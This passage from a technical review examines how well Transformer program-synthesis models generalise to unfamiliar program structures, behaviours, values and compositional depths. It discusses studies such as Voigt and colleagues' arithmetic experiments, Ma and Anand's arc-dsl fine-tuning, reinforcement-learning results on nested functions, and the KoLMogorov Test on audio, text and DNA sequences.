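They measured the distance between programs in two ways. To compare behaviour, they ran each program on evenly spaced inputs, subtracted the mean of the outputs and divided by their standard deviation. They then compressed the result to 32 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, and took the straight-line distance between each pair of programs. Because the outputs are rescaled, this distance compares only the shapes of the programs' graphs. The programs x and x + x are therefore at distance zero, even though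 one would be a wrong answer to a problem that asks for the other.

To compare structure, they represented each program as a tree showing which operator applies to what. They cut the tree into small overlapping fragments, counted them and compressed each program's counts to 32 numbers. Programs that share many fragments are close by this measure, even if they compute different things. The two kinds of distance can differ widely. In a sample of 1,000 programs with up to four operators, many pairs had almost the same code but very different outputs.

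Each problem consisted of 1,000 input-output pairs. A small network converted each pair into a vector, and a Transformer of 2 to 8 layers generated a program from the vectors, one symbol at a time. The largest model had about 14 million parameters, by the usual estimate for this design. Each model was trained on 1 million programs and tested on sets of 1,000 held-out programs. A generated program counted as correct only if its output matched for all 1,000 inputs. The scores are averages over five runs.

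### Changing the proportions

The first experiment was a density shift. Voigt and colleagues drew training and test sets from the same 7 million programs in three ways:

- **Structure-sampled** sets favour programs with rare structures. The chance of drawing a program is proportional to its average distance from its five nearest neighbours.
- **Behaviour-sampled** sets do the same with behavioural distance.
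- **Diverse** sets give every distinct function the same chance, however many programs compute it.

The table shows pass@1 in per cent for each combination, with the mean and the worst case calculated from the three scores.

| Training set | Diverse test | Behaviour-sampled test | Structure-sampled test | Mean | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse | 19.3 | 18.9 | 19.5 | 19.2 | 18.9 |
| Behaviour-sampled | 9.9 | 30.5 | 10.6 | 17.0 | 9.9 |
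| Structure-sampled | 15.5 | 13.2 | 18.4 | 15.7 | 13.2 |

The diverse model has the best mean and the best worst-case score. Of the other two, the behaviour-sampled model has the higher mean because of one very good score, while the structure-sampled model has the better worst case. With ten attempts per problem, the structure-sampled model also has the higher mean, at 41.7% against 38.0% for the behaviour-sampled model.

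The best choice also depends on the expected problems. The behaviour-sampled model would beat the diverse one if more than about 44% of the problems resembled the behaviour-sampled test and the rest were split evenly between the other two tests.

The researchers describe the benefit of diverse sampling as a rise from about 10% to about 19% on unfamiliar distributions. The 10% comes from the behaviour-sampled model, the weaker baseline. On the behaviour-sampled test, which was unfamiliar to both other models, the structure-sampled model scored 13.2% and the diverse model 18.9%, a smaller gain but still well beyond chance. The diverse model's lead on the structure-sampled test (19.5% to 18.4%) may be due to chance, because the sampling error with 1,000 problems is about 1.2 points.

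Voigt and colleagues think diverse sampling works because it covers the space of programs well, so that almost any test item has close neighbours in training. But in their plots, the diverse set is crowded around the centre of both spaces, while the other two sets spread towards the edges. A more important reason may be that less of the training on the diverse set goes to rewrites of the same few functions. There is also evidence from image recognition that variety matters. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) found in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* that models handled new combinations of concepts better when the training data were more varied, not merely larger.

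### Moving outside the training region

For the support shift, the researchers drew a boundary around the central 80% of programs in each space. They trained only on programs inside the boundary and tested on held-out programs from both sides.

| Boundary drawn by | Measure | Inside | Outside | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | pass@1 | 13.1% | 13.1% | −0.2% |
| Behaviour | pass@10 | 35.9% | 36.6% | +2.1% |
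| Structure | pass@1 | 18.8% | 13.0% | −30.5% |
| Structure | pass@10 | 41.6% | 30.5% | −26.6% |

Unfamiliar program behaviour did not lower the model's success rate, apparently because the model could produce new functions with familiar kinds of code. Unfamiliar program structure lowered the first-attempt success rate by 5.8 percentage points, to about two thirds of the rate for familiar structure.

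These comparisons do not show whether the model scored about 13% on the structurally distant programs because they were unfamiliar or because they were harder. A control model trained on programs from outside the boundary could test this. If it also scored about 13% on the distant programs, difficulty would explain the low score. The researchers report no such model.

The share of problems solved was roughly the same at every program length, so models probably don't fail on the distant programs just because those programs are longer. Programs of equal length can still differ in difficulty, but the density-shift results give indirect evidence that rare structures are not generally harder for a model that has trained on the whole space. The diverse model scored about the same on the structure-sampled test as on the diverse test, even though the structure-sampled test contains more rare structures.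 This suggests that unfamiliarity explains at least part of the loss.

The same check casts some doubt on the result for behaviour. Models trained on the other two sets scored 13.2% and 18.9% on the behaviour-sampled test, but the model trained on matching data scored 30.5%. Rare behaviours may therefore be fairly easy to learn. If so, a model trained outside the behavioural boundary might score much more than 13.1% there, which would mean there was a loss that the result did not show.

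Testing in both directions can help show whether models fail on new sequences because they are harder or because they are unfamiliar. In the experiments with shifted sequences, Macfarlane and colleagues also trained models on shifts of 7 to 9 and tested them on shifts of 1 to 3. Learning from examples in the prompt again gave 100% on the familiar shifts and 0% on the new ones. Small shifts cannot be both harder and easier than large ones, so the failures must come from unfamiliarity.

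Larger models did better in all of Voigt and colleagues' tests. Each time the computation grew by a given factor, accuracy rose by roughly the same number of points, so each equal gain took more additional computation than the last. The gap on unfamiliar structures widened in absolute terms as models grew. The researchers see a basic bottleneck in the Transformer design. The evidence for that is thin, because they kept the training set at 1 million programs, stopped at 8 layers and compared no other design.

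### Removing the twins

A held-out program can compute the same function as a program in the training set. If a function can be written in ten other ways, and training includes one in seven of all programs, chosen at random, there is a 79% chance that training includes at least one of the ten. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) argues that a combination of operations is truly unseen only if the function it computes is new. Many test items in the arithmetic experiments would fail that standard. Even a program outside the structural boundary may have an equivalent inside it, and a model that wrote the equivalent would get full marks without producing any unfamiliar structure.

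Voigt and colleagues therefore repeated the experiments with only the shortest program for each function. The best pass@1 score fell from 30.5% to 2.4%. They conclude that the earlier result had depended heavily on including different programs for the same function.

However, the repeat also cut the training set from 1 million programs to 100,000, and it probably made the tests harder, since functions with many rewrites no longer appeared many times. Results for programs outside the behavioural boundary help to separate these causes. Twins have the same outputs, so they always fall on the same side of the boundary, and even in the original experiment no program outside it had a twin in training. Accuracy on those programs also fell, from 13.1% to 0.2%. Twins of the test items cannot explain that fall, so it must be due to smaller and less varied training data, harder tests or both.

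The repeat also changed the ranking of the three sampling methods. The scores are very low, so pass@10 gives a steadier picture than pass@1:

| Training set, without twins | Mean pass@10 | Worst pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Diverse | 5.2% | 3.7% |
| Behaviour-sampled | 6.1% | 2.2% |
| Structure-sampled | 3.5% | 1.7% |

The behaviour-sampled model now has the best mean, but the diverse model still has the best worst-case result. Diverse sampling therefore mainly protects against a bad result on an unfamiliar test. Whether it also gives the best average depends on the data.

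With ten attempts, the loss on unfamiliar structures was larger in relative terms, as accuracy was 3.7% inside the boundary and 1.6% outside. For behaviour, accuracy was 1.3% inside and 1.6% outside, so there was again no loss.

### Does nearness explain success?

On the unfamiliar tests, the problems that models solved were closer, on average, to their nearest training program than the problems they failed were. On the diverse test, there was almost no difference. Voigt and colleagues suggest that the models rely on "fuzzy behavioral retrieval", meaning that they find a familiar function that resembles the target and adapt its program instead of building a solution from basic operations.

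The wrong answers fit this idea. The models wrote invalid code on only about 20 to 26 of every 1,000 problems, and their best failed attempts often came close to the right outputs. But a model that builds programs from parts could also come close if it got one part wrong.

The result for unfamiliar behaviour is harder to explain by retrieval. A model that retrieved similar functions should do worse when the training set has fewer of them, yet accuracy was the same on both sides of the behavioural boundary. Because the control is missing, the result doesn't refute retrieval, but it suggests that familiar structure matters more than familiar behaviour. The researchers say only that success may depend partly on nearness.

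A correlation cannot show that sparsity itself makes programs hard, because programs in sparse regions may be hard for other reasons. A better test would replace the training programs nearest to some test items with others of the same length, then train the model again. This would be practical, since a training run took between 2 and 24 hours on a single graphics card, but the researchers report no such test.

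A similar experiment on images shows how misleading the correlation can be. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) studied CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. CLIP correctly classified 35% of sketches with no close counterpart in its training data and up to 69% of those with near-duplicates. They then removed the 8.3 million training images unusually similar to the test sketches, about 4% of the total, and retrained the model. Accuracy on the sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. They would have expected about 14% from a model trained on a smaller standard dataset that was equally dissimilar to the sketches. Similar images helped, but most of the performance came from something else in the large dataset.

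Whether training on one example helps a language model with another depends on how the two are similar. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on reworded versions of half the problems in a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the half left out of training. Accuracy barely changed when they trained the model on texts that a standard similarity measure ranked closest to the benchmark problems but that posed different problems. Closeness by such a measure therefore doesn't guarantee that training on one example will help with another.

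*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025) proposes a more exact account. Two fragments are functionally equivalent if swapping one for the other leaves the result unchanged. A model can learn this equivalence from contexts where both appear, then make the same swap in a new context. In controlled tests, the number of these shared contexts in training predicted success well. This account would explain why nearby programs often help, since they tend to share contexts, and why distance alone predicts success only roughly. But the tests were designed to rule out other ways of generalising, so they do not show that models rely on swaps in general.

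### Unseen values

The arithmetic experiments always used inputs between −10 and 10, so they don't test numbers outside the training range. Apple's Cadmus system provides some evidence on that. In *A Small-Scale System for Autoregressive Program Synthesis Enabling Controlled Experimentation*, Webb and Ramapuram (2026) trained a 280-million-parameter model from scratch for under $200, using about 80 million short programs that evaluate to "true", such as `3 4 + 7 =`, which means 3 + 4 = 7.

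The model was almost perfect on the mildest kind of test, in which the individual programs were new but came from the same templates as the training programs. Its accuracy rounded to 100% on seven of the nine kinds of program. It reached 92% on completely random programs, which made up only 200,000 of the training examples, and 96% when it had to infer a rule from examples and write it as a program. For instance, given lists labelled 1 if they have more than two elements and 0 otherwise, it should write a test for length.

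In a harder test, the model was given code that computed two numbers and had to choose the correct comparison between them. It was always right when the numbers were within the training range. When they were equal but outside that range, its accuracy averaged 46%. The operations were all familiar, so the errors came from the new values alone. Webb and Ramapuram infer that the model's internal representation of unfamiliar numbers is too imprecise for it to determine whether two of them are equal.

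GPT-5 scored 95% on the same comparisons within the training range. When the researchers gave the symbols new meanings, such as using "9" to stand for 6, GPT-5 produced no useful answers within 2,000 tokens of output, even though the instructions explained every symbol. They take this as a sign that GPT-5 relied on the symbols' usual meanings. The comparison is somewhat one-sided, since the Cadmus model cannot read instructions and would need retraining to use new symbols.

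Released models that find formulas have a similar weakness. *Analyzing Generalization in Pre-Trained Symbolic Regression* (Voigt, Kahlmeyer and colleagues, 2025) tested five of them on 144 known formulas, using data points from inside or outside the numerical range they were trained on. The best of the pure Transformers recovered 31% of the formulas exactly from points inside the range, and markedly fewer from points outside it. PySR, a search program with no pretraining, recovered slightly more than 45% in either case. One Transformer, E2E, kept its numerical accuracy outside the range, probably because it rescales its inputs, but it almost never recovered the exact formula. Rescaling may therefore fix some failures on new values, but a good numerical fit doesn't mean that a model has found the rule.

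### From tiny models to large ones

Voigt and colleagues also use their arithmetic results to explain why large models often score above 90% on coding benchmarks. In their view, internet-scale training data include a very similar problem for almost every test problem. Experiments with such small models can't establish this, especially as the models had to write each answer without intermediate reasoning, a limit the researchers acknowledge.

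The models also could not run their programs. Each problem comes with 1,000 input-output pairs, so a system could run ten candidate programs and keep whichever one matches. The pass@10 scores are therefore what the same small networks could achieve with this simple check. For the diverse model on its own test, the check raises accuracy from 19.3% to 47.1%. Running all 7 million programs on the 1,000 inputs would solve every problem in the test, and an ordinary computer could easily handle the 7 billion evaluations. The low scores reflect the difficulty of writing the right program on the first try, which a large model with access to tools does not have to do.

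Running code can also help a model build unfamiliar programs. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in the ARC-AGI Domain* (Ouellette, 2025) compared several methods on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles designed to require new solutions. The method that composed new solutions best used the results of running code to guide how it wrote the program. It did better than fine-tuning a model on each puzzle at test time, which seemed mainly to bring out knowledge the model already had.

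Tong et al. (2026), in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, trained models to find shortest paths on maps. The models did well on new maps but consistently failed when the paths were longer than in training. More computation at test time improved their results but did not fix this failure. The coverage of the training data limited what the models could do, and reinforcement learning made training more stable without raising that limit.

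## Combining known operations more deeply

Even when a model has trained on all of a language's primitives, a test program may combine them in a new way or stack more of them together. Researchers have tried to teach pretrained models to handle such programs through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce correct solutions that the researchers supply. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a checker scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Two controlled studies reached nearly opposite conclusions about which method teaches combination and whether the skill extends to deeper programs.

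### Training examples that need their depth

Ma and Anand used arc-dsl, the language of 119 grid operations mentioned earlier. In each task, the model writes a program from pairs of input and output grids. They fine-tuned Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, at 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters, and repeated the work on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They scored the models by pass@64, where a program counted as correct only if it gave the right output on every held-out pair. The base model scored 0% before fine-tuning.

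Unlike the two mirror flips described earlier, recolouring a grid and then rotating it is irreducible, because no single primitive does both. But a shorter program can still fit the examples given for an irreducible one. Suppose a program reverses a list and then takes running sums. If the only visible input is 4, 4, 4, the reversal changes nothing, and running sums alone give the right output of 4, 8, 12. The input 1, 2, 3 rules out the shorter program, because the full program gives 3, 5, 6 and running sums alone give 1, 3, 6.

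Ma and Anand therefore screened both the programs and the examples. They compared each program's behaviour with that of tens of thousands of shallower ones and discarded any that matched. They then chose input-output pairs on which the shallower candidates failed. To see whether both steps mattered, they fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter model on each combination and tested it on new two-primitive tasks:

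| Programs in the training data | Pairs chosen to rule out shallower answers | Ordinary pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible | 18.3% | 6.9% |
| Reducible | 0.6% | 0.1% |

No choice of input-output pairs can distinguish a reducible program from its shallower equivalent, since both give the same output on every input. For irreducible programs, the model scored less than half as well when trained on ordinary pairs as on carefully chosen ones, probably because many of the ordinary pairs looked solvable in one step, so the two-step answers taught it only a longer way to write something simple.

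When Ma and Anand raised the number of single-primitive examples from 550 to 1,000, or added random two-primitive programs, scores stayed between 0% and 2.2%. Training with irreducible programs gave scores of 17–25% across the three sizes of Qwen3, and larger models scored higher. The score rose steadily from 0% to 33.6% as the number of irreducible examples increased from 0 to 250.

The solved tasks covered 139 of 427 pairs of primitives, which Ma and Anand take as evidence that the model did not just memorise pairs. The count alone doesn't show this, because 250 training examples could include all 139. Knowing how many of the solved pairs were absent from training would help.

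The number of two-primitive examples was also held at 100 while irreducible examples, which require two steps, were replaced with reducible ones, which do not. The last column of the table below gives the score divided by the number of irreducible examples that remained.

| Examples with a shallower answer | Tasks solved | Percentage points per remaining good example |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 14.7% | 0.18 |
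| 30% | 13.4% | 0.19 |
| 54% | 10.6% | 0.23 |
| 77% | 3.6% | 0.16 |

Ma and Anand conclude that reducible examples destroy what the model would otherwise learn. But the score per irreducible example hardly changes, so most of the drop in score could come from having fewer irreducible examples. Training a model on 23 irreducible examples, without the 77 reducible ones, would show whether the reducible ones do harm or just don't help. Either way, a dataset nominally full of two-step programs may contain few that teach two-step reasoning.

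### Transfer between depths

The next experiment added irreducible three-primitive programs to the training data. Each test set had 500 tasks.

| Test tasks | Solved with no three-primitive examples in training | Solved with 250 | Solved with 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two primitives | 20.4% | 24.4% | 28.2% |
| Three primitives | 1.0% | 9.2% | 10.6% |
| Four primitives | 1.4% | 3.0% | 2.4% |

A model that solved a fifth of the two-primitive tasks solved almost none of the three-primitive ones until it was trained on three-primitive examples. Those examples also raised its two-primitive score by almost 8 points. Ma and Anand attribute this to shared parts, since a three-step program contains shorter sequences of steps. Training on shallower examples helped little with deeper tasks. On the four-primitive tasks, the score rose from 1.4% to 2.4%, a difference of five solved tasks, which could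 easily be chance.

Reinforcement learning did not help models combine more primitives than they already could. A model fine-tuned only on single primitives still produced no combinations. For a model that could already combine two, reinforcement learning raised pass@64 by 2.1 points, but the gain disappeared with 256 or more attempts. Ma and Anand tried two standard algorithms, GRPO and PPO, and scores on three- and four-primitive tasks stayed flat under both. They conclude that supervised examples set the limit on depth and that reinforcement learning mostly makes programs within that limit easier to sample.

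### What carries over from grids to sequences

Long series of some grid operations easily reduce to short ones. Any series of flips and quarter-turns of a square gives one of eight results, each reachable in at most two operations. Some sequence operations are also redundant. For example, sorting a reversed list gives the same result as sorting the original. A generator that stacks random operations will therefore label some shallow patterns as deep, for both grids and sequences.

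Shallow answers are harder to rule out for sequences than for arc-dsl tasks, because an arc-dsl task has several pairs of inputs and outputs, while a sequence task has one output and no input. In the DSL of Yoran and colleagues, a single fixed list can also produce any sequence, so every program is reducible in the strict sense. A more useful condition for sequences is that no shallower program is about as short. Yoran and colleagues keep only the shortest program sampled for each sequence, which removes some reducible programs, but only where the sampler also drew the shorter version.

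The percentages from the grid experiments are therefore a poor guide to scores on sequences. The lesson about data is more likely to apply, because it depends on whether an example requires combining operations, not on whether the example is a grid or a sequence.

### Reinforcement learning on nested functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) report a more optimistic result in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. Their model read a short piece of code that applied one or more functions to a string, and had to predict the output rather than write a program. For instance, if one function removes adjacent repeats and the next reverses the string, "tihess" becomes "tihes" and then "sehit".

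The researchers used 25 functions with meaningless names, such as func_16. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was first given the function definitions and wrote worked answers. The researchers kept the correct answers, deleted the definitions and fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 examples, so it had to learn what each name meant. They then split the functions into two groups. They trained the model by reinforcement learning on combinations from one group, rewarding only correct outputs, and tested it on combinations from the other.

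Training on single functions gave about 90% accuracy on them, but less than 25% on chains of two and almost 0% on longer chains. Training on chains of two raised accuracy on chains of three from 5% to about 30%, and on chains of four from 1% to about 15%.

Yuan and colleagues also tried rejection fine-tuning, in which the model trains on its own correct answers. Trained this way on the same pairs, the model scored only 15% on new pairs and at most 2.6% on chains of three, compared with 64% and 27% for reinforcement learning. They conclude that a model needs both combined problems and reinforcement learning. *OMEGA* found that reinforcement learning on isolated mathematical skills usually failed to carry over to combinations of those skills. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the training giving no reward for combining them.

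The mistakes also changed. Yuan and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to classify the model's answers to three-function problems. Before reinforcement learning, more than half of the answers ignored the nesting and over a third misunderstood it. After training on pairs, 28% of answers were correct, and most of the rest (about 55% of all answers) followed the nesting but got an individual function wrong. The model had therefore largely learned to follow nested calls.

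Some of the test problems were shallower than they look. The list of 25 functions includes two that rotate a string, two that repeat it and two that interleave it with another. Another reverses the order of words, which has no effect on a single word. But this cannot explain the improvement, because the model trained only on single functions scored near zero on chains of three in the same test.

The benefit of reinforcement learning also grew with more attempts. On chains of five functions, the lead over the model without it widened from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. If reinforcement learning had only made fairly common answers more common, extra attempts should have narrowed the gap, as they did on the easier problems. The original model might still have been able to produce correct answers, but too rarely for any to appear in 1,024 attempts.

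### Why the two results differ

Both studies rewarded only fully correct answers, so the reward does not explain their disagreement. Their results on supervised training do not really conflict, because the fine-tuning that failed for Yuan and colleagues used answers the model had already produced, while Ma and Anand supplied correct programs that their base model had not found in 64 attempts.

The tasks differ much more. In the string task, the prompt states the whole combination, and each extra function adds one more step to carry out. In the grid task, the model has to work out the combination from examples. With 119 primitives, there are 14,161 ordered pairs and about 1.7 million ordered triples. Many of these are invalid because one primitive returns a type that the next cannot accept, but the number of candidates still grows quickly with depth, so 64 attempts cover a much smaller share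 of them.

Results on mathematical problems give some support to this explanation. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on prompts that chain two problems, where the answer to the first feeds into the second. It reports that this raised accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58% to 78% for a 30-billion-parameter one. As in the string task, the prompt specifies how the parts fit together.

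The models also started with different chances of success. GRPO and related algorithms compare several attempts at the same problem and reinforce the better ones, so if every attempt fails, the model learns nothing from that problem. Yuan and colleagues drew 16 attempts per problem. At a success rate of 15%, at least one of those attempts is correct 93% of the time. Before it had seen three-primitive examples, Ma and Anand's model found a correct program for only 1% of three-primitive tasks in 64 attempts, so reinforcement learning on those tasks would have had almost no correct attempts to learn from.

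#### A test of the starting point

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) varied this starting chance directly. The task uses strings of five digits and two operations. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the result. Applied in that order, they turn 47213 into 72134 and then 02134. Each problem requires two to four operations, using each kind at least once, and the model earns a reward only if every intermediate string is correct.

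Qu first fine-tuned three small models on both operations separately. Each model then carried out single operations almost perfectly, but none solved any held-out combination in 64 attempts per problem. Some copies of the models also received 100 or 300 examples of combinations. All then went through the same reinforcement learning, and the table shows pass@1 before and after it.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
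|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| Plus 100 combinations | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| Plus 300 combinations | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

Training logs for Gemma, a small Google model, show that it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before reinforcement learning began. Perfect command of the separate operations was apparently not enough for it to start learning to combine them, but those few successes were, seemingly without any examples.

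*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) found the same pattern in an arithmetic task with unfamiliar symbols. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five subproblems helped a 1.5-billion-parameter model considerably if its fine-tuning had included chains of two. Without those examples, reinforcement learning gave no improvement, even though the model could solve the subproblems individually. The paper notes the tension with Yuan and colleagues' results. Llama's success on nested functions may be due to its pretraining, since ordinary code contains many nested calls.

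These experiments explain when reinforcement learning can begin to work, but they don't test whether it works at greater depths than those used in training. Qu used two to four operations in both training and testing, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues used three to five subproblems in both. Qu's extra examples may have helped partly by showing the model how to set out a multi-step answer, because leaving out a step forfeited the reward.

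Solving some problems before further training doesn't guarantee large gains either. In Qu's experiment, a model that solved 18% of problems in 64 attempts rose to 48% on the same measure. Ma and Anand's fine-tuned models solved a similar share of two-primitive tasks but gained only about 2 points. The number of primitives may explain much of this difference. With two operations and explicit instructions, a correct answer reinforces a routine that works on every other problem. A correct program for recolouring and rotating a grid helps a model much less in recognising a different pair of operations from examples. One could test this by training one copy of a model to predict the outputs of arc-dsl programs and another to write the programs, then comparing how far each generalises.

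#### Partial credit

A different reward might also have helped the grid models. *RL Grokking Recipe* tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on writing programs, in a language invented for the study, for a simulated factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. Before training, the model solved none of the problems in 128 attempts each, and reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward brought no improvement.

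In *RL Grokking Recipe*, the researchers then gave partial credit for each test case a program passed. The share of fully correct programs stayed below 1%. After they switched back to the pass-or-fail reward, there was little visible progress for about 450 steps, and then the share rose quickly to almost 100%. The test problems came from the same family as the training problems, so this is evidence that the model learned a new kind of program, not that it could transfer to deeper ones. It also shows that failure under a pass-or-fail reward need not be permanent. Partial credit would be easy to give for number sequences, for example by counting how many terms a program gets right, though a program can match many terms and still use the wrong rule.

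### New structures or likelier ones

Many of these experiments measure depth by counting steps, which gives little evidence of whether a model can build an unfamiliar structure of the same size. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) separates size from structure using Countdown, a task in which the model must write an expression that uses each of several given numbers once to reach a target. Given 4, 3, 2, 2 and the target 16, one answer is 2 × 2 × 3 + 4.

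Park and colleagues generated their data by choosing the pattern first and then finding numbers to fit it, so that all patterns were about equally common. The usual method draws random expressions, which greatly favours simple sums. The pattern A + B + C + D can arise in 120 ways, while A / (B − C / D) can arise in only one.

In one experiment, researchers removed the pattern A / B + C from training, along with every four-number pattern built from it. The base model could already write such expressions but very rarely did so for the puzzles that needed them, even with many more attempts. After reinforcement learning on the remaining patterns, a 1.5-billion-parameter model used the removed ones successfully, mastering the three-number version before the longer ones. The model therefore learned when to use a form it could already write, which is also most of the difficulty in finding a program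 for a sequence.

A model trained from scratch gives clearer evidence of whether a procedure is new, because researchers can know everything in its pretraining data. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* describes a Transformer that first learned only chains of simple symbol replacements. After reinforcement learning, it merged several replacements into a single valid step and solved problems that the original model rarely solved even with far more attempts. This happened only if pretraining had organised the replacements into procedures for simplifying an expression, as practice on the separate replacements was not enough.

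After training on puzzles with three and four numbers, Park and colleagues' models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters also solved 68–75% of five-number puzzles and 41–45% of six-number puzzles within 32 attempts. But larger puzzles don't necessarily need deeper expressions. A balanced expression with five or six numbers can be three operations deep, the same as a lopsided one with four. The scores therefore show that the models could write longer expressions, but not how much deeper those expressions could be.

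The shape of an expression affected accuracy even when its size was fixed. For four-number expressions with division as the outermost operation, the 1.5-billion-parameter model was right 88% of the time when each side contained two numbers, 77% when the left side contained three, and 61% when the right side did. Park and colleagues suggest that the last shape is hard because the model has to write the division sign before it has worked out the complicated part that follows. The gap was smaller in larger models.

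If they are right, the order in which a language writes its operations could affect how well a model combines them. The six-line program in the opening example computes its pieces first and joins them in the last line, so the model doesn't have to choose the outer operation in advance. The same pattern could be harder to produce in a language that nests these operations inside one long expression.

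## From generated sequences to real data

The experiments on composition used artificial rules to generate both training and test items. Yoran and colleagues tested whether models trained on random programs could also write programs that reproduce recordings, articles and genomes. Their larger model was right on 92.5% of new sequences from the generator, but on at most 0.1% of real sequences of 128 numbers. The model transferred poorly to real data, though part of the gap is due to what the test requires.

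### The KoLMogorov Test

The DSL behind the training data for their benchmark, the KoLMogorov Test, has four classes of primitives:

| Class | Primitives |
|---|---|
| Initiators, which create a sequence | a fixed list; a range, with or without a step; one number repeated |
| Modifiers, which change a sequence | reverse it; repeat it; substitute one value for another; cut out a part; take the n largest or smallest numbers; add or subtract a constant, or take remainders; take running sums |
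| Filters, which keep some of its numbers | even numbers; odd numbers; non-zero numbers |
| Mergers, which join two sequences | concatenate; interleave; add, subtract or take remainders position by position |

For example, a program might create the range 10 to 14 and the fixed list 7, 3, 9, 1, 6, reverse the list, and interleave the range with the reversed list. The result is 10, 6, 11, 1, 12, 9, 13, 3, 14, 7.

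The sampler described earlier draws the number of initiators uniformly from 1 to 5 and the length of each fixed list uniformly from 5 to 25. It applies some non-mathematical modifier, such as reversal, with probability 0.4, and any particular one with probability 0.1. After a modification, it keeps the original sequence for further use with probability 0.2. The mathematical modifiers and mergers also have probabilities of 0.4 for the group and 0.1 for each operation.

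Yoran and colleagues trained their two SeqCoder models, with 1.5 billion and 8 billion parameters, on 10,000, 100,000 or 1 million of the resulting pairs. Before this training, the smaller model solved only 11.6% of the problems in a standard set of short Python exercises.

The real data came from three sources, with one megabyte of each data type:

- **Audio** came from LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded audiobooks, in three formats. In the 16-bit format, each sample of the sound wave takes two numbers. In the 8-bit format, it takes one, at lower quality. The third format, MFCC, describes the sound's main features by coefficients, which the researchers rounded to whole numbers between 0 and 255.
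- **Text** came from Wikipedia, with each character stored as one or more bytes.
- **DNA** came from the human reference genome. Its files use upper and lower case for the four letters, which makes eight symbols.

The researchers cut most of this material into sequences of 128 numbers. The table gives accuracy at that length for SeqCoder-8B and for GPT-4o, which had no special training for the task. It also gives compression rates for gzip and for a language model with arithmetic coding. The language model's rates don't include the size of the model.

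| Data | SeqCoder-8B, accuracy | GPT-4o, accuracy | Gzip, compression rate | Language model, compression rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 92.5% | 44.7% | 0.94 | 0.45 |
| Audio, 16-bit | under 0.1% | 69.5% | 1.15 | 0.70 |
| Audio, 8-bit | 0.1% | 36.4% | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| Audio, MFCC | 0.1% | 83.8% | 1.25 | 0.74 |
| DNA | 0.0% | 50.3% | 1.18 | 0.75 |
| Text | 0.0% | 54.2% | 0.78 | 0.61 |

On the generated data, SeqCoder-8B reached a compression rate of 0.38, better than both the language model and gzip, which reached 0.59 even when it compressed the whole megabyte at once. The specialised training worked for the patterns it covered. SeqCoder-1.5B, also trained on a million pairs, reached 84.5% accuracy on generated sequences but did no better than the larger model on real ones.

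GPT-4o reproduced far more of the real sequences, but nearly all of the correct answers the researchers inspected were programs that wrote the sequence out verbatim. The untrained models' scores are also out of date. At the end of June 2026, the public leaderboard run by Yoran and colleagues still listed only gzip and the models from the original paper, and it listed some of GPT-4o's scores under Llama-3.1-405B.

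### Partial success on short sequences

SeqCoder did better on shorter excerpts of real data. In a test on 10,000 MFCC sequences of 16 to 64 numbers, even the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on only 10,000 pairs wrote correct programs for 27.2% of the 16-number sequences. Models trained on 100,000 or 1 million pairs did much better on short sequences, and the 8-billion-parameter model did best. All of them did poorly on sequences of 64 numbers. In a separate test, SeqCoder-1.5B wrote correct programs for 6.5% of 64-number MFCC sequences, compared with 86.6% of generated ones.

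More training pairs also delayed the first mistake on long sequences, though not by much. On MFCC sequences of 128 numbers, Yoran and colleagues recorded how often the output of the 1.5-billion-parameter model went wrong within the first 16 numbers:

| Training pairs | Error within the first 16 numbers |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | over 99% |
| 100,000 | 93.5% |
| 1 million | 88.7% |

The model trained on 10,000 pairs reproduced 16 numbers on their own in more than a quarter of cases, but it almost never got the first 16 right when 112 more followed.

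The model trained on a million pairs seems to go wrong from the start on long real sequences, perhaps because the programs they need have an unfamiliar overall structure. If it made independent errors at a constant rate, its 6.5% accuracy at length 64 would imply that it gets each number right about 95.8% of the time, and it would get the first 16 right in about half of all cases. But in the sequences of 128 numbers, it got the first 16 right in only 11.3%.

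The researchers also tried execution feedback, training SeqCoder-1.5B on programs in which a comment after each line shows the sequence that the line produces. In one version of the test, the model wrote the comments itself, and in the other an interpreter ran each line and supplied the true result.

| SeqCoder-1.5B, length 64 | Generated | Audio, MFCC |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 86.6% | 6.5% |
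| Comments in training only | 77.6% | 8.6% |
| Comments in training, real results in the test | 75.9% | 8.7% |

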